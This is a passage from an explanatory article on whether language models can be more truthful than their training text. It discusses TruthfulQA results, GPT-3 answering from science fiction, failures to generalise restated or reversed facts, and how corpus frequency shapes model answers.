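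Something still has to make the model answer like a reference article. A prompt or later training can do this, and the learned preferences for certain sources described earlier could too. But none of this helps if the reference articles contain the same misconception as the posts, or if the articles and posts look the same.

### Where the comparison with labels breaks down

Much false text is not a mistake in the way a mislabelled photograph is. Novels, jokes and quotations contain false statements that a model should predict accurately. When Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, it answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. The writers of those stories made no error for a majority of other writers to correct. The model went wrong by answering a factual question as if it were part of a story.

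Unlike a label, a fact can also be worded in many ways. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models used a fact less accurately after training on one repeated sentence than after training on restatements, questions and implications. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models can recognise a fact stated in one direction but miss the logically equivalent reverse. The models did better when the sentence began with the name more common in the pretraining text. Many statements of a fact in one form therefore don't fully count as votes for it in another form.

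A classifier gives one answer to each picture, but a language model's answer depends on the prompt. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness nearly tripled GPT-3's share of true answers on TruthfulQA. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three points, so the prompt mainly made the model less likely to commit to an answer. Post-training can change the answers further, so a chatbot's output is a poor measure of what the model learned from the corpus alone.

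### Does the corpus limit how truthful a model can be?

Models may be unable to exceed the accuracy of their training text on questions where its writers share an error. The early TruthfulQA results support this, because models that imitated human text better produced more falsehoods. So does the finding that models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer, although these models may share more than training text. A model's estimate of what people commonly say also seems to affect its answers. In *On Fact and Frequency* (2025), models' estimates of how often people make a type of statement helped predict whether they would label a piece of misinformation false.

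The other possibility is that a model can reject a common falsehood because it conflicts with the rest of what it has learned. This fits the findings that larger models improved without post-training, that models learned facts from indirect evidence, and that blatant falsehoods were harder to instil than plausible ones. In Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, models also favored a coherent false rule much less when the solutions included checks that exposed it.

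The improvement on TruthfulQA can't settle the question, because training data changed as well as models. Newer corpora may contain the test's own answers, or more pages that correct these misconceptions. The true answer may also be the most common one in the relevant text. Even if most people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, for example, articles on the subject may debunk the idea more often than they repeat it.

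Both views can be right about different errors. A medical myth conflicts with a lot of other text about the body, so a model has some basis for rejecting it. A wrong birth date copied into every biography may conflict with nothing else in the corpus, and a model would then have no way to detect the error.
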